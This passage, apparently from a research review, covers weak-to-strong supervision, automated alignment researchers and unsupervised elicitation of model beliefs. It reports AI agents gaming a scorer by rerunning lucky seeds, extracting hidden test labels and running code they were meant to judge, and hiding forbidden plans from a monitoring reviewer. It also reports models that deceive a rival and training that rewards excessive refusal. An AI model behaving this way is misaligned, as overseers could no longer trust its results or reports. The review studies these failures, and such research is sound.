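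Generalizing from easy problems to hard ones may be even more difficult. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did about as well as before or slightly worse.

### A few correct answers on the real task

EleutherAI, an open-source research group, repeated the original experiment in 2024 with public models and without using correct labels to decide when to stop training. A model with half a billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion. The researchers used four separate sets of examples: one with correct labels to train the supervisor, one with weak labels to train the student, another with weak labels to decide when to stop, and one with correct labels for the final test. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that weren't too easy to be informative, so the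 basic effect doesn't depend on using correct labels to choose checkpoints.

The improvements held up less well. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain wasn't statistically significant. Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit from it at this model size, so this doesn't contradict their results with larger models. None of the other changes helped consistently. EleutherAI concludes that an overseer would still need a validation set with labels more reliable than ordinary human judgment, to confirm that the student had learned the intended task.

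In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that unlabelled data can't always replace such a set. In their example, every question has three features, u, z and v, each equal to 1 or −1 at random. The supervisor's answer is 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. The true answer is either ½u + v or its negative.

If the truth is ½u + v, the supervisor's mean squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so training on the weak labels has increased the error. If the truth is the negative of this, the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so training has reduced it. The questions, the supervisor's answers and the student's answers are identical in both cases, so an overseer could not tell which case applies, however much more unlabelled data they had. Any rule for deciding must be wrong at least half the time in one of the cases.

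The overseer is missing fairly little information, at least in the linear models that Li and Cai study. To choose the best mixture of m supervisors, the overseer needs to learn at most m − 1 unknown quantities about the truth, however large the student is. The overseer can estimate these from a modest number of correct labels. The labels may contain errors, but the errors must average out to zero for every kind of question. Labels with the systematic mistakes that people are likely to make on work they don't understand would not meet this condition.

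## Automated researchers scored against hidden labels

Human researchers can check a method against the correct labels only as often as they have time to revise and rerun it. In two 2026 studies, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave this work to AI agents. The agents invented training methods, ran the experiments and sent the results to a separate server, which scored them against the correct labels without revealing the labels.

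### Nine agents and an unlimited scorer

In the first study, published in April, Wen and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on weak-to-strong supervision. A model with half a billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat responses was better. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each agent got a deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The agents shared findings and code, and could request a score as often as they wanted.

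Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 cumulative hours of work that cost about $18,000. When the agents were not given separate starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the researchers' best.

The comparison favors the agents, which had many more hours, began with the researchers' code for the earlier methods, and were free to invent new ones. The 0.97 is also the best of many scores on the same test set. Wen and colleagues report no score on chat data withheld from the scorer, so nobody knows how far the result would fall on fresh data.

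The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. Some kept random seeds that happened to do well, and in an extreme case an agent trained each new generation of models on the output of a model that had scored well by chance. Agents recovered some of the test labels through the scoring service. On the mathematics data, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the weak supervisor. On the coding data, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, or worked out which solutions came from the same model and how often that model was right. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new exploits.

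Testing on new questions removes the advantage of a lucky random seed but may not remove that of a shortcut. Wen and colleagues found that methods relying on patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on test questions that were harder or came from a different source. They therefore ran the main search on the chat data, which offered fewer shortcuts. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that used such exploits.

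Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of search. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same exploits appeared.

Limiting the number of scores an agent receives guarantees that some label information stays hidden only if the limit is small compared with the test set. On a test of 500 yes-or-no questions, the number of correct answers can take 501 values, so one exact score carries at most log₂ 501, or about 9 bits of information. The labels contain at most 500 bits. Ten scores can therefore reveal less than a fifth of that information, whereas a limit of 1,000 scores rules out almost nothing. Real scores reveal much less than the maximum because an agent can largely predict them.

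### Trying the ideas elsewhere

To test whether the agents' ideas generalized, Wen and colleagues applied two that the agents had found on the chat data to the mathematics and coding data. They allowed themselves to retune hyperparameters but not to add or remove components.

| Idea | Chat data | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best idea | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second idea | not stated | 0.75 | worse than no method |

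The best idea carried over to both mathematics and code, and its PGR on code was still double the human baseline. The second idea depends heavily on the strong model's own guesses before training, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics. Wen and colleagues don't say which score guided the retuning. If it was PGR on the new data, these figures also include some advantage from selecting on that score.

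They then tried an idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The method treats each weak label as evidence to weigh against the strong model's own opinion. Before any training, it asks the strong model which of two responses is better, using several phrasings and both orders. It also estimates how often the weak supervisor errs on examples of each kind. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a response y is the better one,

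P(y | weak label) ∝ P(weak label | y) P(y),

where P(y) comes from the strong model's opinion. The strong model trains on these probabilities, and the method repeats the estimate with the trained model.

Suppose the weak supervisor labels response B as better than A, and its labels are right 70% of the time. If the strong model gives A a 90% chance of being better, the combined probability that A is better is 79%, so the method overrules the weak label. If the strong model gives A only 60%, the combined probability is 39% and the weak label stands. A strong model whose probabilities are all close to 50% would leave the weak labels almost unchanged.

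Something like this seems to have happened with Sonnet 4. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise, and Wen and colleagues report that the model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to draw out the model's knowledge because they had it answer with only a single letter. Its preferences might have been clearer if it had reasoned first, but they haven't tested this. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

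According to the technical account, the method tested in production had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97, which nobody seems to have tried at production scale. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* nevertheless reports that the winning method's effect vanished in production, and Anthropic's summary also describes the tested method as the agents' most effective.

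### Ten alignment failures

The second study, which Chen and colleagues published in August, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a different job. For each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, five agents looked for ways to train it out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They worked for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far, then chooses a new method.
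2. It writes a short paper describing the method. The system freezes this description before the agent sees any result, so the agent can't rewrite its reasoning to fit the score.
3. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects it if it uses benchmark data, or training data written by Claude or any other stronger model. A second monitor checks that the description matches the code.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
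5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and posts the result.

Several of these rules address problems from the first study. The agents submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they can't change their answer to a single test question and watch the score. The test questions are stored under a user account that the agents can't read. The ban on stronger models prevents Claude from teaching its own behaviour to the small model.

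Three to five benchmarks measure each failure. For each benchmark, the evaluator computes the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves,

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is perfect. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which punishes uneven progress. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of only 32%. The evaluator also rejects methods that significantly lower the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

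These are the figures for the best method on each failure, as Chen and colleagues report them:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Games a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79% |
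| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
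| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per failure, and Chen and colleagues caution that taking the best of about 150 noisy scores biases the result upwards. The benchmarks average around 200 test examples, which allows a rough estimate of the bias. Suppose a failure has four benchmarks, the untrained model scores 50% on each, and 150 methods all have a true score of 70%. The winner's reported share of the gap would be about 9 percentage points too high if the methods' errors were independent, or about 6 if they had a correlation of one half. A bias of that size would matter for sycophancy, where the reported share is 26%, but it can't explain most of the improvement on deception or reward hacking.

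The other tests suggest that most of the improvement is real. On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. The gains also held when the researchers applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The final audit used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents new scenarios and converses with the target, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge, so it may share some blind spots with the Claude agents that designed the methods.

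The check on general ability was fairly weak. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each method still passed because the test was too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a revised version of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe general ability as "largely" preserved, a qualifier missing from the original abstract.

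### The human comparison

The agents also outscored 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. But this compares the winners of long searches with single human proposals. The best agent method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

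The human researchers also received no scores and couldn't revise their ideas, so the result combines any difference in the quality of ideas with the benefit of access to the scorer. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. A test could separate the two by letting people revise their ideas against the same leaderboard, or by scoring the first method each agent proposed.

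### One benchmark or several

Chen and colleagues repeated the prompt injection search but scored methods on only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it scored −11.9% and 2.0% on two others from the usual set. The agents had found a method that did well on the benchmark without making the model much more resistant to hidden instructions in general.

However, the same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the benchmark that the main study kept hidden for this failure. Anyone who had checked only that benchmark would have concluded that the method generalised well. A single hidden test can therefore miss a narrow solution if the test resembles the one whose score the agents were trying to raise.

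In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams of eight agents were given one benchmark each and together trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks. Each team's winning method averaged about the same as the untrained model on the scores the team hadn't been trying to raise. Using a single benchmark also rewarded models for refusing harmless requests. On one of the three, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

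The researchers conclude that agents should work on as many benchmarks as possible. This makes narrow solutions harder to find, but it requires several good measures of the same failure.

### How much the final choice matters

Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard for two failures. They included only methods that had passed the checks on general ability and improved every benchmark. Lower audit scores are better:

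| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Going from the median method to the top one brought little or no further improvement. There may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or the small models may already have been close to the best behaviour they could learn in half an hour. Chen and colleagues add that improvement may have continued, but too slowly to detect with four methods per failure.

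If the pattern holds, choosing the winning method gains little, since a method picked at random from this list would often do about as well. But the random pick would still depend on the benchmarks. The agents used the scores to decide what to try next, so the scores partly shaped even the median method, and the list excludes methods that the benchmarks had shown to be harmful or useless.

### Using the audit as the score

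In the main experiments, the Petri audit was informative because the agents hadn't used it to choose anything. Chen and colleagues gave up that independence in some later experiments by having the agents try to raise the Petri score. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

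The 65% result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, and having a weaker model align a stronger one is closer to the situation that worries alignment researchers. However, the result comes from the same kind of audit used to select the winner, so it needs a separate test before it can count as evidence of better behaviour in general.

In similar week-long searches on two larger open models, agents came very close to the limits the researchers set. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the best acceptable submission scored 21.6 on a combined measure of ten failures. Another scored 48.0, but the evaluator rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. The winner passed that check exactly at the limit, and on a model with 72 billion parameters the winner passed by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. Among hundreds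 of submissions, some will pass a check by luck.

### What cheap search changes

An agent in the second study cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. At the agent's price, a project can compare thousands of variants with the ground truth.

Testing many variants is a fairly mild problem by itself. In the earlier example of equally accurate methods, going from 20 attempts to 10,000 would only about double the selection noise, from 3.8 points to 7.9.

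The danger of leaking hidden labels is greater when each score influences the next attempt, because small leaks accumulate. Suppose each score reveals a quarter of a bit about the test labels. A person who checks 40 times learns at most 10 bits, too little to matter on a 500-item test. A team of agents that checks 4,000 times could learn up to 1,000 bits, twice as much as 500 yes-or-no labels contain. A scoring service that was safe enough for people may therefore be unsafe for agents.

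Agents may also look for leaks more persistently than people do. In the second study, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents tried to imitate the benchmarks in their training data or to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one flagged method, a lucky repeat, reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, where they often stated their intentions, so it might miss an agent that didn't state them.

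Evidence from other automated research is mixed. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) finds that the successful strategies of machine learning agents tend to be simple, which limits how closely they can fit one test set. But when the researchers gave agents access to individual validation examples and pushed them to maximise the score, the agents found strategies that didn't work without that access. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) points out that an automated researcher can change its hypotheses, code and data in response to the same score, which gives it more ways to overfit than an ordinary hyperparameter search. The paper's remedy is to freeze the chosen methods and evaluate them once, after the search.

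Other researchers have started to control the error rate during the search. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes REUSE, a procedure for deciding when a self-improving system should adopt a change. In live experiments, existing procedures had false promotion rates of up to 20.7%, while REUSE had a rate of zero.

Such procedures help keep a score tied to the quantity it measures, but they can't show that the quantity is the right one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are mainly concerned with this second problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that much alignment research consists of judgments that people make badly and can't easily check, such as what a set of test results implies about a more capable model. Agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that those reviewers miss. Agents that share training may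 also make the same mistakes, so a large body of their work could look like much more independent evidence than it is.

Chen and colleagues reply that their own task is safer to automate because benchmarks chosen in advance decide whether a method works. This is a reasonable defence for failures such as sycophancy. The agents' access to scores is mostly fair there, because a developer who wants to reduce sycophancy in the next model will still have the benchmarks and can run the same search again. The eventual users of weak-to-strong supervision will not have a scorer. Anthropic hopes that methods agents find on problems with known answers will also work on problems without them, in which case the overseers would need only the finished method. Given the mixed results on code and the failed trial on Sonnet 4, it is unsafe to assume that any particular method will do so.

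The search depends on existing benchmarks, even for well-known failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a new or very rare failure may have no benchmarks, and their agents would then have no score to improve.

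## Finding what a model believes without labels

When no benchmark exists and nobody can check the answers, the model itself may be the best remaining source of correct answers. A language model can learn the answer to a question in pretraining and still output something else, for instance because it imitates a common misconception. Unsupervised elicitation tries to recover the model's best judgment without using any correct answers. Researchers call that judgment the model's knowledge or belief, as shorthand for information about the world encoded in its parameters. The methods train without labels, but most published results depend on labels elsewhere.

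### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), about a year before Burns led the weak-to-strong experiment at OpenAI. CCS uses a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

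1. The researchers turn each yes-or-no question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. They run both versions through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Otherwise the clearest difference within a pair would be its last word.
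4. They train a probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability that the statement is true.
5. To answer a question, they average the probability of the "Yes" version with one minus the probability of the "No" version.

If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the two versions, the loss for one pair is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term rewards consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe could minimize this term by always giving 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The researchers train the probe ten times from random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss, which they can identify without labels.

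Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. When the researchers put a series of absurd answers before each question, one model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. But putting correct answers before each question had a similar effect on the model, so this isn't clear evidence that CCS can find the correct answer when a model's output is false.

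### Where the labels come back

The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", because a probe that gets every answer backwards is just as consistent and confident as one that gets every answer right. Burns and colleagues scored both readings on the test set and reported the better one. Taking the better score slightly inflates the results of random guessing, so a probe that guesses on 400 questions would average 52%. Knowing which reading to use gives a much larger advantage. Someone who chose between the two readings by tossing a coin would score either 71% or 29%, and 50% on average.

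This leak is easy to repair. Burns and colleagues describe a way to tell which of the probe's two groups is the true one, which works in principle if the model understands "and". When the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them should be false, so the claim that both are true belongs in the false group. The Claude agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* used a simpler rule in a method that reached a PGR of 0.93. They chose the reading of the groups that agrees with the weak supervisor's labels more often than not. Those labels don't need to be very accurate. If they are 60% accurate, the probe is 70% accurate and their errors are independent, the correct reading agrees with the labels 54% of the time and the reversed one 46%. With a thousand unlabelled questions, the rule would pick the correct reading about 99% of the time. It fails if the weak labels are mostly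 wrong, as they could be on questions about a popular misconception.

The choice of layer can also depend on labels. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default, and for models with two stacks of layers they chose the stack with the lower loss. They later found that middle layers worked better in some models, but they needed labels to discover this. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), later researchers have often picked the layer where true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. That calculation requires labels, and the best layer differs between tasks, so a layer chosen on a labelled task may be wrong for an unlabelled one. The agents' method instead keeps the layer with the lowest CCS loss, which requires no labels but helps only if a low loss indicates truth.

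The wording of the prompt can also affect accuracy. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) tried three natural prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy was poor under the standard prompt and better when the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally. They see no principled reason to prefer either prompt, so a developer who keeps the more accurate one is using the correct answers to choose it. Averaging over many prompts, as Burns and colleagues did for their main results, avoids this but includes some bad prompts.

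The least visible use of labels is in building the dataset. Burns and colleagues balanced the classes, and step 3 of their method depends on this. Suppose that truth adds 1 to some activation when a statement is true and subtracts 1 when it is false, and that a share π of the "Yes" versions are true. The variance due to truth is then

4π(1 − π),

which is 1 for a balanced dataset, 0.36 if 90% of the answers are yes, and 0.04 if 99% are. If every answer is yes, subtracting the average removes the difference entirely. The probe would have to find truth in a signal that has almost vanished, while every other difference between the questions remains.

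A developer could balance ungraded questions by estimating their answers with a weak classifier and resampling, but the classifier might itself be following the wrong feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that CCS needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases, so someone must already have removed the ambiguous questions. *Position* (2026) discusses how human supervision also enters "unsupervised" vision models through their data and objectives.

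### The most prominent feature

Farquhar and colleagues object to the idea behind CCS as well as to how researchers have tested it. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and let h be 1 if the property holds and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h is perfectly consistent and confident, because the two values add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. Its loss is therefore zero, and its answer to every question is h. The loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions.

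The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or even that a weighted sum of activations could express it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. The task was to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones, and they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. Two standard methods that ignore consistency, principal component analysis (PCA) and clustering, also identified the word instead of the sentiment.

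They then replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt was atypical in saying that everyone always copied Alice's answers, and a model trained to follow instructions needed a more emphatic version before the result was as clear. In a subtler test, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, gave her wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the correct answers in this test.

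Farquhar and colleagues expect that checking more logical relations than negation would exclude features for random words but not features for a person's beliefs, since those beliefs are also fairly consistent. Training on internet text likely favors representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Burns had suggested that there might be few enough truth-like features to list them all and identify the one that represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues think there are too many, but they did not count them in their experiments.

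### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to solve this problem by looking for labels that fit together as a single concept. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), scores a whole set of labels at once:

U = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I.

Here P is the pretrained model's probability for label yᵢ on example xᵢ, I is the number of logical contradictions, and α is a constant. The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the model can predict each label from the others. Suppose the examples include the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. Labelling both claims true gives a high score because both follow from one idea of harmlessness. The penalty for contradictions discourages trivial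 solutions, such as labelling every claim true.

There are far too many possible labellings to try, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or returns to an earlier one, and assigns the label that the model considers most likely given the others.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, it tries the consistent combinations for the pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
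4. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls by Δ, it accepts with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T shrinks during the search, so early mistakes don't trap it.

The researchers set α by how quickly the search accepted labels, without a validation set. They then trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from other sources. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

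| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the better chat answer (Alpaca) | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Guessing which blogger is male | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 | – |

ICM beat CCS even though CCS had help from the labels, since the best layer and reading for its probes were chosen by test accuracy. On the blog task, where people are only about 60% accurate, ICM recovered an ability that human labels failed to bring out. The researchers also used a variant of ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

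One task was designed to make ICM fail. In each pair of poems, the "better" one was the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects a poem's quality with the sun. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work, concludes that people still have to describe the task. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) similarly proves that self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generated the data well.

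A few labels can help when the missing information is someone's values. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), ICM predicted how different groups would answer survey questions, and people then supplied the four answers it had predicted with the least confidence. Accuracy improved substantially for the three groups with the worst predictions, including by 33% for Nigeria, but didn't change significantly for the others. Using labels is fair here because people can say what they value, though they couldn't label a fact that nobody knows.

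### How much of the result was ICM?

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) identifies a leak in the TruthfulQA result. The only consistency rule ICM is supposed to use is that two different answers to a question can't both be true. The experiment instead grouped answers by their correct labels and required answers in the same group to get the same predicted label. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. The rule required them to be labeled all true or all false, so a model that was sure Rome was wrong would label the others correctly too. The leak probably explains only part of the 90.9%, since Wen and colleagues found that removing the consistency rule made TruthfulQA results only moderately worse. Using rules that follow from the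 answers themselves, such as treating two different numbers as contradictory, fixes the leak.

Much simpler methods also came close to ICM. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between asking it directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples, presumably because the examples made the task and expected format clear. Feeding the model's own predictions back as examples, while enforcing consistency, closed 83% to 100%. Matching correct labels on these tasks is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The match was also found only with training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, correct labels added roughly 10 points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at that size.

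Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM with the published code and original settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. They declined to report the peak because a user without labels wouldn't know when to stop. Label-free reinforcement learning can fail in a similar way. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, the accuracy of voted labels declined steadily before performance collapsed.

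### Three harder tests

Several of the same researchers then tested methods on less tidy datasets in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). They tested CCS, PCA and prompting methods, including a relative of ICM that needs less compute. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, in which a probe learns from correct labels on an easy task and then judges a harder one. The easy task here was comparing the sizes of numbers. They scored many of the results by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

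The first challenge added a prominent feature other than truth. The methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem, and the prompt said that a professor favoured one answer, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When one solution had odd punctuation instead, most lost less than 5 points, and with a change of tense, most lost less than 2. A model presumably represents a professor's opinion more strongly than odd punctuation.

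Natural features also caused problems. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, the answers from every method except ensembles of PCA probes matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On online comments, every method except the relative of ICM tracked toxicity at least about as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked only about explicitness.

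The second challenge was imbalance, as in real monitoring, where attacks are rare. Methods had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after training on examples that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. With 99% or 100% safe examples, only the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use those examples, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the study, adds that the unsupervised methods were already weak on the balanced version because of features such as the length of the answer.

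Imbalance didn't always hurt performance, however. On mathematics, CCS and PCA got worse when all the training solutions were correct, but did as well as before or better when all were incorrect. The variance argument predicts the same harm in both cases, so it can't be the whole explanation.

For the third challenge, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and undecided about the politics. They measured this as the share of the variance in all the scores that comes from within the mathematics scores,

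½Var(G) / Var(X),

where G is the scores on mathematics and X an equal mixture of both kinds. The share is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and approaches 100% if the political scores all cluster around the average mathematics score. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. Some had learned to separate mathematics from politics. The relative of ICM ended up marking all the liberal opinions as correct.

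No technique was reliable on all three challenges. Combining many probes, or training one probe on both the CCS loss and the easy labels, helped only sometimes. The study didn't test ICM itself, methods that fine-tune the model, or weak-to-strong methods, and some of these might do better. The researchers acknowledge that mixing school mathematics with politics is artificial.

Even this study used labels that a user would not have under its own rules. Canavan and colleagues took activations from the layer where CCS did best on the ordinary mathematics problems, and used AUROC to choose how to read each unsupervised probe's output. Choosing the reading this way can only raise the probes' scores, which makes their failures more convincing. The choice of layer is harder to interpret because the best layer differs between tasks. A probe may have failed on political statements partly because the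 researchers had chosen its layer for mathematics.

### Failures that nobody sees

In all these experiments, the researchers found the failures by checking the correct answers. Without those answers, a user who applied CCS to the reviews with Alice's opinions would see a low loss and confident, consistent predictions, just as if the probe had found the sentiment. Canavan and colleagues worry about applications such as detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice, where an inadequate method "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically".

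Checking the method on questions that people can grade doesn't remove this risk. In an extreme example from *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), language models told the truth to an ally and deceived a rival. In conversations with the ally, the true answer was always the answer the model was supposed to give, so a probe trained on correct labels from those conversations couldn't learn to distinguish the two. In conversations with the rival, the two differed, and the probe's AUROC for truth was 0.006, meaning it ranked the answers almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the truth could still be recovered.

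Informed human opinion is likely to be right on the questions that people can grade. On those questions, a probe for what experts believe and a probe for what is true would give nearly the same answers, so both would pass an overseer's checks. The probes would differ on the questions that experts get wrong, which are the ones the overseer needs help with.

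## What the cases share and where they differ

In all eight cases, someone used the answer before the final scoring. The cases differ in whether users will also have the answer, and in how much using it changed the result. In the table, "not measured" means no study behind that row reports scores both with and without the answer.

| Case | Privileged information | Route | Will the target setting have it? | Measured with and without? | Difference found |
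|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots trained in simulation | The simulator's hidden state | Training signal | Yes, during training | Yes | Pinto and colleagues: 15 of 15 real attempts succeeded with it, 0 of 15 without |
| Imitation and offline learning | The true return of each policy | Selection, stopping | Imitation: no. Offline: for a few policies | Yes | Hussenot and colleagues: adversarial imitation scored 1.10 on the humanoid with it, 0.06 to 0.31 with settings from other tasks |
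| Simulated judges | The true reward or a gold score | Training signal, stopping | Only where people can judge | Labels: yes. Stopping: **not measured** | Christiano and colleagues: human labels were between half as efficient as perfect ones and equally efficient |
| Preferences from a stronger model | The stronger model's judgment | Training signal | For small models: yes. For the most capable model: no | Judge: yes. Rubrics: **not measured** | *Grad2Reward*: a copy of the student gave 94% of the gain from a judge twenty times its size |
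| Self-correction and self-training | The answer key | Stopping on each answer, choice of checkpoint | No | Self-correction: yes. Checkpoints: **not measured** | Huang and colleagues: GPT-3.5 scored 89.7% on CommonSenseQA with it, 41.8% without |
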